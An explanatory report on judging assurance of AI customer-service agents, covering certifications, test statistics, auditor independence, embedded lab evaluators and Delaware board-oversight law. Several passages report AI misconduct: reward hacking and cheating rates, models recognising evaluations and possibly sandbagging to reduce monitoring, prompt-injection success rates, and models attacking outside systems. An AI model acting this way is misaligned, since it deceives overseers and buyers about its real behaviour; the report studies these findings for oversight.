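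The seller next gathers evidence of its working practices, legal and governance policies, and technical safeguards. Schellman writes that AIUC's team then helps the seller close any gaps. AIUC also runs the technical tests, so this help raises a question about its independence. Buyers might ask for the original list of gaps as well as the final report, because a seller that set a limit on refunds only after an outsider suggested it may need closer watching than one that had a limit from the start.

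AIUC then tests the agent with adversarial scenarios, which are situations designed to make it fail. Schellman and the Cloud Security Alliance, which publish the same description, list hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), prompt injection, data leakage, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs among the risks. ElevenLabs says the testing involves thousands of simulations. Fin, which sells customer-service agents, says in its glossary entry *AIUC-1 Certification* that, before the final report, the tested agent's seller also deals with the weaknesses the tests expose.

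Using a test to find and fix weaknesses is sensible, but it makes a later pass harder to interpret. If testers find that a false message about a manager's approval gets the agent to issue a refund, the seller can block that message, and the agent will pass when the testers send it again. The same trick in different words might still work. The buyer should therefore ask whether the last round used new attacks and how the agent did in the first round.

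An outside firm then audits the evidence and decides whether the seller conforms to the standard. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of operational controls, covering governance, policies and processes. AIUC-1 therefore includes a good deal of evidence about the organisation, although the certificate concerns the agent. Documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements. A procurement team that wants to know how the agent behaved should find out which requirements the assessors tested and which they judged from paperwork.

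At the end, Fin says, the seller receives a certificate, an audit report with the test results, and a badge for its website and sales material. A buyer is most likely to see the badge first, though it is the least informative of the three. The certificate lasts twelve months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. Quarterly tests are better than an annual audit because an agent's model can change at any time. But if the model developer replaces the model the day after a retest, the retailer's agent could handle about 120,000 conversations with the new model untested before the next test.

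### System cards and STAR for AI

In a system card, a model developer describes a model's abilities, the safety tests the developer ran and the results. A procurement team can use the card to find weaknesses that the seller's brochure omits. However, the card covers the model before the seller adds its own instructions and tools. The developer is also describing its own product, so a card without an outside assessor is disclosure rather than assurance in the sense of ISAE 3000. Some developers include results from outside testers, and those sections deserve more weight.

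A seller may run its agent on a different model from the one whose model card attracted the buyer. For example, a developer may publish its most detailed results for its strongest model, while the seller runs most refund conversations on a cheaper one. So the procurement team needs the exact name and version of every model in the agent, including any that the seller uses only when the main one is overloaded.

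The Cloud Security Alliance runs a public registry called STAR for AI. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire based on the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix and publishes the answers. Level 2 adds outside evidence, mainly an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Publishing the answers has some value because competitors, customers and former employees can read them and object to false ones. But a Level 1 entry is still a company's description of itself, and most of what Level 2 adds is about the organisation rather than its AI agents.

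| Document | Claim | Scope | Assessor | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | The seller's controls met the chosen criteria and operated effectively | The system in management's description, sometimes without suppliers | Independent accounting firm | Usually the past six to twelve months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation runs an AI management system that meets the standard | The activities and sites on the certificate | Certifying body, preferably with accreditation | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits |
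| EN 18286 | The provider's quality management system meets the standard, and so presumably Article 17 | The provider of a high-risk AI system | Often the provider itself; for some systems, an outside body that a government has authorised | No single fixed term |
| AIUC-1 certificate | The agent and the seller's controls meet the standard | The agent, tools and versions agreed at the start | AIUC for technical tests, an audit firm for the audit | Twelve months, with quarterly retests |
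| System card | The model behaved as described in the developer's tests | One model or family of models | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | The time of testing, usually before release |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The company's answers about its controls are true | The service named in the registry | The company itself | The date of the answers |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | As Level 1, with outside evidence about the management system | The service and the certificate's scope | Certifying body for the certificate | The certificate's term |

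None of these documents normally shows whether the agent would stay within the board's limit on wrong refunds under the retailer's own policy. To calculate that, the procurement team has to ask for test results in a form it can use.

### What 5,000 trials without a failure can show

Suppose the seller ran 5,000 trials of its refund agent and found no wrong refunds. By the three-divided-by-trials rule, the upper limit on the true failure rate is 0.06 per cent. The rule comes from the probability of seeing no failures, which is (1 − *p*) to the power of 5,000 if the failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent. That probability is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.06 per cent, and lower when *p* is higher. Across 40,000 monthly conversations, the upper limit amounts to 24 wrong refunds and a loss of up to $4,800, which are within the board's limits of 100 wrong refunds and $20,000.

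The seller can satisfy the board without a perfect score. With six failures in 5,000 trials, the upper limit is about 0.24 per cent, or 95 conversations a month. A seventh failure would raise it above 100. A few failures can slightly reassure a buyer, since they show that the trials were hard enough to expose some.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent and representative, and test sets often are neither. A seller might write 50 refund requests and have a language model reword each one 100 times. If the agent handles all 100 versions of each request the same way, the 5,000 trials contain no more information than the original 50. The upper limit then rises to nearly 6 per cent, or about 2,300 conversations a month.

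Real test sets usually fall in between. Statisticians allow for the overlap by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of versions of each request and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 100 versions and a correlation of only 0.1, the 5,000 trials are equivalent to about 459 independent ones. The upper limit becomes 0.65 per cent, or 260 conversations, well outside the board's tolerance. The buyer should therefore ask how many different situations the trials covered before asking how many trials were run.

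A representative test set contains each kind of request in roughly the proportion that the agent will meet. Suppose late returns make up 10 per cent of the retailer's conversations, or 4,000 a month, but only 1 per cent of the seller's 5,000 trials, or 50. Even if the agent handled all 50 correctly, it could still make about 230 wrong refunds a month on late returns, and the seller could still report "no failures in 5,000". The retailer can avoid this by drawing the test requests at random from its own past conversations, after removing personal data.

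### Why attacks are not a sample of ordinary use

The thousands of simulations behind an AIUC-1 certificate cannot support the 0.06 per cent figure, however well AIUC runs them. Testers choose adversarial scenarios that they expect to cause trouble, rather than sampling at random from the conversations a retailer's agent will have. The failure rate in these simulations therefore does not estimate the failure rate in use.

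Gray Swan (2025), an AI safety start-up, invited people to attack 22 language models in a public competition run with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Over a month, participants made 1.8 million attempts to produce 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, and about 62,000, or 3.4 per cent, succeeded. That rate doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations end in harm, because participants were competing for $171,800 in prizes and could learn from what had worked. The rate might also have been quite different with more skilled entrants or another week.

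An adversarial test overstates the rate of ordinary errors when most consumers are honest, because its requests are deliberately dishonest. But it can understate the danger from a real attacker, who can keep trying beyond the limits of the test budget. If all 5,000 of the seller's trials had been attacks and none had worked, the true success rate could still be 0.06 per cent per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who sends 1,000 fresh messages has about a 45 per cent chance of at least one success, and can then reuse the message that worked.

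The retailer could try to combine the two kinds of result. If 400 of its monthly conversations are attacks that succeed 2 per cent of the time, and the other 39,600 go wrong 0.05 per cent of the time, it should expect about 28 wrong refunds a month. The figure of 400 is the weakness of this estimate, because attacks could rise to 2,000 in a weekend once someone posts a working message online, and nearly all of them might succeed.

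In adversarial testing, a single successful attack proves that a weakness exists. When testers fail, their effort gives the buyer a rough idea of how much work an attack would take. A useful report would therefore include the testers' skill, the hours they spent, what they knew about the agent, and how much money they could move before a limit stopped them. The retailer's board would learn more from "Two specialists worked for a week and extracted $600" than from a pass mark.

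### Different models from the same developer

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison launched in December 2026, gives procurement teams reason to stop treating a developer's reputation as evidence about all its models, as they sometimes do. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. For example, a refund agent rewarded for closing complaints might mark one as resolved without paying anyone.

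Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a cheating rate of 62.8 per cent in this test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google uses the name Flash for its faster and cheaper models, the kind a seller with 40,000 conversations to handle has reason to choose.

On prompt injection, however, iAfrica reports that two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best, with attackers compromising them 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time within 15 attacks. These figures do not show how often Argon or Carbon would cheat, because the two tests measure different things. But a buyer who chose Flash because Google's models led on prompt injection would have had no warning of its cheating rate. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives much higher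 prompt injection rates for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (64.7 per cent) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (94.3 per cent). Nvidia's model came last on this measure even though Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia, which is some evidence against favouritism. Gray Swan says that it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's argument that the target rate of cheating should be very close to zero, because agents meet chances to cheat many times a day. An agent that met ten such chances a day would cheat about once every 12 days at a rate of 0.8 per cent, and about six times a day at 62.8 per cent. These figures are illustrations, because Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, like an attacker's messages, are not a random sample of a retailer's work. The scenarios are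 better suited to comparing models than to predicting losses.

Models from the same company can also behave similarly on a single test. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, using 475 runs per model. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five took shortcuts or prohibited actions. OpenAI's models cheated in 11.4 to 14.1 per cent of runs and Anthropic's in 7.8 to 9.1 per cent. With that many runs, chance alone could explain the gap between OpenAI's highest and lowest rates. UK AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its checks may have missed some cheating.

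In that study, knowing the developer would have given a buyer a fair idea of the result, but in Gray Swan's tracker, Google's prompt injection results would have been a poor guide to Flash's cheating. A procurement team cannot know in advance whether a developer's record will carry over, so it needs results for the exact model the agent uses and the risk in question. It also needs tests of the finished agent, because the seller's instructions and limits can make a weak model safer or a strong one more dangerous.

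### When a model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would in use, but models can increasingly tell tests from real use. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic found its models recognising some evaluations and changing their behaviour. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says that models may notice evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. It also considers whether models might *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below their ability, perhaps to make deployment more likely or to reduce monitoring.

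In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated work as research assistants in an AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers also examined whether the models could tell an evaluation from real use, and how readily they did so. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that by December a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

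An agent that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. In the worst case, it would behave better in every trial it recognised as a test. If it recognised 96 per cent of the seller's 5,000 trials, only the other 200 would show how it ordinarily behaves. The upper limit would then rise from 0.06 per cent to about 1.5 per cent, or about 600 conversations a month. More trials of the same kind would help very little, because the agent would recognise most of those too.

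The retailer can probably make realistic tests more easily than the laboratories can. A test refund request can look just like a real one, whereas a test for sabotage requires an unusual story, which a model may recognise as a test. Anthropic has also been making its tests more realistic by building scenarios from real internal transcripts, though it does not think realism alone is enough. The retailer can replay its own past conversations through a copy of the agent that has the same tools and a payment system that moves no money. It should remove obvious clues, such as an order number of 12345 or a customer called Test User.

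Operating staff's monthly sample of live conversations almost entirely avoids the problem of the agent recognising a test, because the conversations are real. Staff can also check each refund against the policy without relying on the model's account of its reasoning. The retailer gets this evidence only after buying the agent, which is a good reason to start with a low refund limit and raise it as more monthly samples show no problems.

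## Whether the assessor is independent

Until the retailer has live conversations to sample, it has to rely on someone else's results, and the seller often has a say in who produces them. ISAE 3000 bars a seller from assessing itself, but an outside firm can satisfy that rule and still have reasons to please the seller. The retailer can uncover most of these reasons by asking who chooses the assessor, who pays, who sets the scope and who may stop publication.

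A seller that chooses its assessor can pick one known for leniency, and a seller that pays the assessor can take next year's contract elsewhere. If the seller also controls the scope, it can keep the payment tool out of the tests. If it can stop publication, it can mislead buyers even when every assessor is honest. Suppose the refund agent has a serious flaw that any competent assessor has a 70 per cent chance of finding. If the seller hires three firms separately, there is about a 66 per cent chance (1 − 0.7³) that at least one will miss the flaw, and the seller can show buyers only that firm's report. The retailer would then read an honest report from a competent firm without knowing that the seller had hired two others.

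### When the seller chooses and pays

For both SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001, the seller chooses and pays the assessor and proposes the scope. The seller also decides who may read its SOC 2 report, and it does not have to announce a failed ISO/IEC 42001 audit. A procurement team can partly make up for this by requesting last year's report and asking whether the seller has recently changed auditors.

Professional rules limit some conflicts of interest. Accountants may not own shares in a company they examine for a SOC 2 report, or take a fee that depends on the result. Accredited certification bodies may not act as consultants on a management system they certify. But a firm can obey these rules and still want the seller's business next year. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, argues in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that audit firms compete for repeat business, and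 that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. This is an experienced practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement. Factories in India provide better evidence of what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Separate technicians repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings. The other plants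 kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. Duflo and colleagues found that this more accurate reporting led the audited plants to reduce their emissions.

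Companies choose and pay their own assessors for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001, as plants did under the old system in Gujarat, so the experiment is strong evidence that who chooses and who pays matters. It can't show which of the two matters more, because the researchers changed the choice, the payment and the rechecking together. Nor does it suggest that half of all SOC 2 reports are false, since the two professions have different rules and different penalties for breaking them. The plants also had a regulator reading their reports, whereas a procurement team can do little more than refuse to buy.

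Leniency may be harder to catch in assessments of AI agents than in pollution audits. The law limits the concentration of pollutants from a chimney, and a second technician can measure it, so a lenient auditor in Gujarat had to write down a false number to pass a plant that exceeded the limit. A lenient assessor of an AI agent that handles refunds can choose easy requests for the test and record every result truthfully.

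Rechecking is the easiest part for a buyer to copy. The retailer could ask to rerun 50 of the seller's 5,000 trials, chosen at random, on the same version of the agent. If 5 per cent of the recorded passes were really failures, the rerun would have about a 92 per cent chance of exposing at least one. An agent may answer the same request differently on another day, so one mismatch would justify questions but wouldn't prove the report false. A single retailer can't assign auditors by lottery, but a group could keep a list of acceptable firms, pick one at random for each seller and charge sellers a standard fee.

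### AIUC's overlapping roles

A seller seeking an AIUC-1 certificate also chooses its auditor. It has unusual freedom over the scope because, according to Zeltser, the standard does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides what counts as one and which one to certify. A more serious objection, which Zeltser reports from the security researcher Zack Korman, is that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step of certification. Korman's argument has five premises, some more worrying to a buyer than others.

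AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard. Many publishers of standards want companies to adopt their work, which gives these publishers some reason to avoid requirements that most companies would fail. Buyers can at least read AIUC-1 and judge how demanding it is.

AIUC also accredits the auditors, so an auditor that thought AIUC-1 too easy would have to criticise the company that lets it do this work. Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 are accredited by authorities separate from the standard's publisher, but AIUC-1 has no such outside authority.

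Accounts differ on who runs the technical tests. By one account, AIUC runs them, even on safeguards that it helped the seller put in place. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security testing for AI, says the accredited auditor is responsible for performing and validating them. A buyer should ask whose staff ran the tests.

AIUC issues the certificate and risks losing customers if it refuses to certify them. Withdrawing a certificate may be even harder. Mindgard found no public procedure for handling a failed quarterly retest, so the retailer cannot assume that anyone would tell it if the agent failed.

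AIUC also sells insurance to companies that hold the certificate. This gives AIUC another reason to pass an agent, because each company it certifies is a possible insurance customer.

AIUC would therefore often gain from being lenient, though this does not show that it has passed an agent it should have failed. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Zeltser still advises buyers to treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone tested the agent-specific controls.

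AIUC also has a smaller conflict of interest that buyers could easily miss. According to Mindgard, its investors include Ben Mann, a founder of Anthropic. Anthropic's models compete with others for use in the agents that AIUC certifies.

### Whether insurance makes AIUC stricter

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason not to certify unsafe agents, because AIUC would suffer directly from the losses those agents would cause. An insurer that pays claims out of its own funds would indeed have a strong reason to test carefully.

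AIUC's position seems to be weaker than that. Mindgard, citing unnamed media reports, writes that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. A partner, reportedly the insurer Beazley, issues the policies and pays the claims. AIUC designs the cover, sets the price and keeps a commission on the premiums. It may earn a further commission when claims are low.

Suppose, as an invented example, that certified sellers pay $10 million a year in premiums. AIUC keeps 20 per cent, or $2 million, and receives another 5 per cent in years with few claims. If careless testing adds $5 million in claims, the insurer pays the $5 million and AIUC loses its $500,000 bonus, a tenth as much. If AIUC instead refuses the riskiest quarter of sellers and premiums fall to $7.5 million, it earns $1.875 million even with the bonus. That is less than the $2 million it would earn by certifying everyone and losing the bonus. These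 figures exclude any certification fees.

That comparison covers a single year. An insurer that kept losing money would probably cut AIUC's commission or end the partnership, and either could cost AIUC more than a missed bonus. The founders' reply is therefore partly convincing. AIUC has more to lose from bad certificates than a rating agency had from bad ratings, but less than the insurer does, so a procurement team might ask whether the insurer did its own examination of the agent before agreeing to cover it.

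The incentive also applies only to losses that lead to insurance claims. A seller can hold the certificate without buying a policy, and then its agent's mistakes cost AIUC nothing in claims. Even with a policy, wrong refunds of $20,000 a month might fall below the deductible. The courier who lost work over a false accusation of theft would probably never make a claim. Insurance gives AIUC more reason to prevent one $5 million loss than thousands of small errors, and the retailer's agent is more likely to make the small errors.

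### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Model developers have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had much less freedom as recently as June. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) had warned in January that outside evaluators often received limited access, information and time, which can make their results less reliable.

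In September, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work on those terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. The table compares three of the arrangements.

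| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | No veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly question them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records. OpenAI selects the staff they may interview | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
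| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests. OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* is the main source for the terms on which evaluators work at Anthropic. It reports that other evaluators there have fewer rights than METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, still needs approval to publish. A buyer who reads that "independent evaluators" examined a developer should find out which evaluators did the work and on what terms.

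Both companies chose their own evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual staff that Transluce sends, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The payment arrangements are better. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which supplies computing power and office space. METR is funded by donations and accepts no pay for its assessments, but AI companies give it access and free tokens for using their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A developer could withdraw both, so METR still has something to lose.

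Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for evaluations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would resemble the central fund in Gujarat.

OpenAI's other two assessors, METR and Goodfire, have different tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI itself calls this narrower than METR's proposal. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. That work is useful, but Goodfire will be checking models that it is also helping to improve.

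### Redaction and delay

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR did this work under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic redact any information that was not already public. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

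METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) included conclusions that were unwelcome to Anthropic. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report understated how much its AI development was accelerating. METR published the review in the month when Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, which is good evidence that Anthropic could not, or would not, suppress an awkward finding.

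However, readers cannot check the finding themselves, as Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. METR disclosed that Anthropic had made redactions and described the important ones, so readers know roughly what is missing. Without such a description, readers could wrongly take a lack of detail in the report as a sign that the investigation was not thorough.

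Apollo faces a further restriction at OpenAI, according to Apollo's terms as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the AI blogger thezvi. For example, if an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only once OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence from the people most likely to know about a failure.

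The restriction on Transluce would matter little to the retailer, whose agent runs on a released model. Services Australia would have had more reason to object, because the agent that broke into its Medicare portal was an internal model, and Transluce could not have published results about it under these terms. Only a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would have received the unredacted findings.

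Delayed publication can also leave buyers uninformed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense when a finding would show attackers how to get past a safeguard. Meanwhile, though, the retailer might keep using the affected model without knowing about the problem. A delay with no fixed end could block publication altogether, so a buyer should look for a deadline in the agreement.

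### Getting close without being captured

Critics of OpenAI's programme want assessors to have more access to its staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

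Other critics worry that assessors get too close to the people they assess. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Yet Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Both worries are reasonable. Working near a company's staff is often how an assessor meets the people who know where the problems are, but it also makes the assessor less likely to be harsh.

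Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner answers to a regulator that can demand records by law, and the bank cannot choose a friendlier one. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and cannot compel it to hand anything over, though it can complain publicly about what Anthropic withholds, which may embarrass the company.

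### Who counts as an auditor

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks AI developers to have outside auditors or evaluators assess their safeguards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to make these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation.

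Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and was the first firm that AIUC accredited to audit against AIUC-1. Rules of this kind would probably favour Schellman over research groups such as METR. Desai discloses in the article that Schellman provides these services, and the gap in the Accord exists whether or not Schellman would profit from filling it.

Desai says an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls it is reviewing. The same article praises a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1, a standard that Schellman audits against. If AIUC's team helps a seller close gaps and then tests the result, the AIUC-1 half deserves the same scrutiny.

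OpenAI reads the Accord more loosely. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it says the work of its four assessors supports its commitments under the Accord. The assessors are research organisations with expertise in how models behave. According to thezvi, none of their assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Audit firms are used to such questions from SOC 2 examinations, but they may be poorly equipped to tell whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. Desai accepts that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

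Even well-qualified evaluators can run short of time. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, and Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. A procurement team reading such a report should ask how many days the assessors had and how much of the evidence a person read.

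## What boards ask for

Directors seldom read an assessor's full report. When they decide whether the company may keep using an agent, they usually rely on a few pages written by executives, some of whom want the agent approved.

### Oversight and management

Managers run the company, and directors oversee them. In the retailer's case, managers choose the refund agent, set its limits and correct its mistakes. Directors make sure that the managers do this work, that bad news reaches the board and that somebody acts on it.

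*In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in 1996, is still the best-known judgment on which matters need a board's attention. Chancellor William Allen wrote that the law requires the board itself to authorise only the most significant acts, such as a merger or the appointment of a chief executive. Employees make most other decisions without the directors' attention, though Allen noted that these ordinary decisions can seriously harm a company.

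A retailer's refund agent makes thousands of routine decisions, too many for the directors to review. A director who rewrites the agent's instructions has started managing, which leaves nobody above the managers to question the result. The board can decide whether an agent may move money and how much the company can afford to lose. It can also insist on being told when something goes wrong, and Delaware's courts have made this last task a legal duty.

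### From Caremark to Blue Bell

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts decide what duties their directors owe them. Oversight claims are usually derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf, often against its directors. The shareholders of Caremark, a healthcare company, argued that its directors should have stopped the payments to doctors that led to criminal indictments. The company paid $98.5 million in one settlement with private payers alone.

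An earlier ruling counted against the shareholders. In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court had said that directors with no cause for suspicion need not set up "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. Allen read this narrowly, to mean only that directors may assume employees are honest unless they have grounds to suspect otherwise. He said they must still try in good faith to make sure that a reporting system gives them timely and accurate information about the company's business and its compliance with the law. The board decides how much detail the system provides.

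Shareholders rarely win such a claim. Under *Caremark*, only a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as not trying to set up a reporting system, shows the bad faith needed for liability. Allen thought this strict standard probably helped shareholders, because capable people would otherwise be less willing to become directors. He called the claims against Caremark's directors extremely weak and approved a modest settlement, which included a compliance committee of four directors that would meet at least four times a year.

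For years the duty looked largely theoretical. In 2015, Blue Bell Creameries, an American ice cream maker, had a listeria outbreak. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A lower court dismissed a shareholder's suit because it thought Blue Bell plainly had safety controls and the shareholder was really complaining about how well they had worked.

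Delaware's Supreme Court reversed that decision. In *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) wrote that the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. According to the complaint, no board committee oversaw food safety, the full board had no regular process for discussing it, and no protocol told managers when to pass safety reports upwards. It also alleged that managers received warnings during a crucial period, but directors received no material information about food safety. The lack of oversight mattered more because Blue Bell sold only ice cream, so food safety was central to the whole company.

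A retailer with good logs, a weekly test and a conscientious head of customer service could still resemble Blue Bell as the shareholder described it if none of the findings reached the board.

The 2019 ruling let the suit continue without finding the directors at fault. The case went to trial only this year. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said the directors would very probably win, though their testimony about the reporting system, or the lack of one, had drawn skepticism from the court. The outcome also matters to Delaware, which competes with Nevada and Texas to be the state where companies incorporate. Frank Favia, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, told Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* that a ruling friendly to boards could give Delaware's court an edge over those states, while one that made directors' jobs harder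 could have the opposite effect.

### Boeing's board reports

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to reach defective rivets, and didn't put them back or record the removal. Shareholders sued, drawing on three years of reports to Boeing's board for 95 pages of warnings that the directors had allegedly ignored.

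The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in August 2026. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, quote the court's concern that the shareholders' theory would turn Boeing's thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Two board committees had monitored aircraft safety, and the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality.

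The ruling also narrowed what counts as a *red flag*, a warning so serious that ignoring it amounts to bad faith. Yim, Cohen and Weiden explain in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that directors must have seen the warning, and that it must have made the need to act unmistakable. It must also concern misconduct similar to what later caused the harm, and go beyond routine business risks. Judges treat a board's response to lesser warnings as a business decision and will not second-guess it.

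Another Delaware judge had been stricter a year earlier. Yim and colleagues report that, in a case about Regions Bank, the court accepted that a disgruntled former executive's complaint could be a red flag, and that several weak warnings could together amount to one. The bank's directors had taken a year and a half to end an illegal practice while the bank looked for ways to replace the revenue, and the judge thought the delay could show bad faith. Boeing's board, by contrast, had made no apparent decision to let the company break the law.

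The Boeing ruling should encourage candid reporting about agents, because Boeing's detailed reports helped its directors. Delaware law lets shareholders demand some of a company's internal records, so an executive might be tempted to write vaguely in case a hostile lawyer later reads the report.

In 2022 and 2023 the board received reports that the company had for years been breaking the rules on certifying finished work and recording the removal and replacement of parts. Management described its efforts to fix the problem, which had brought no meaningful improvement. The court did not think these reports called for the board to act, and that may be legally correct. But workers then removed four bolts without recording it. A board can meet its legal duty by receiving and discussing reports, so directors who want a safe agent have to ask for more than the law requires.

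### Lawsuits about AI

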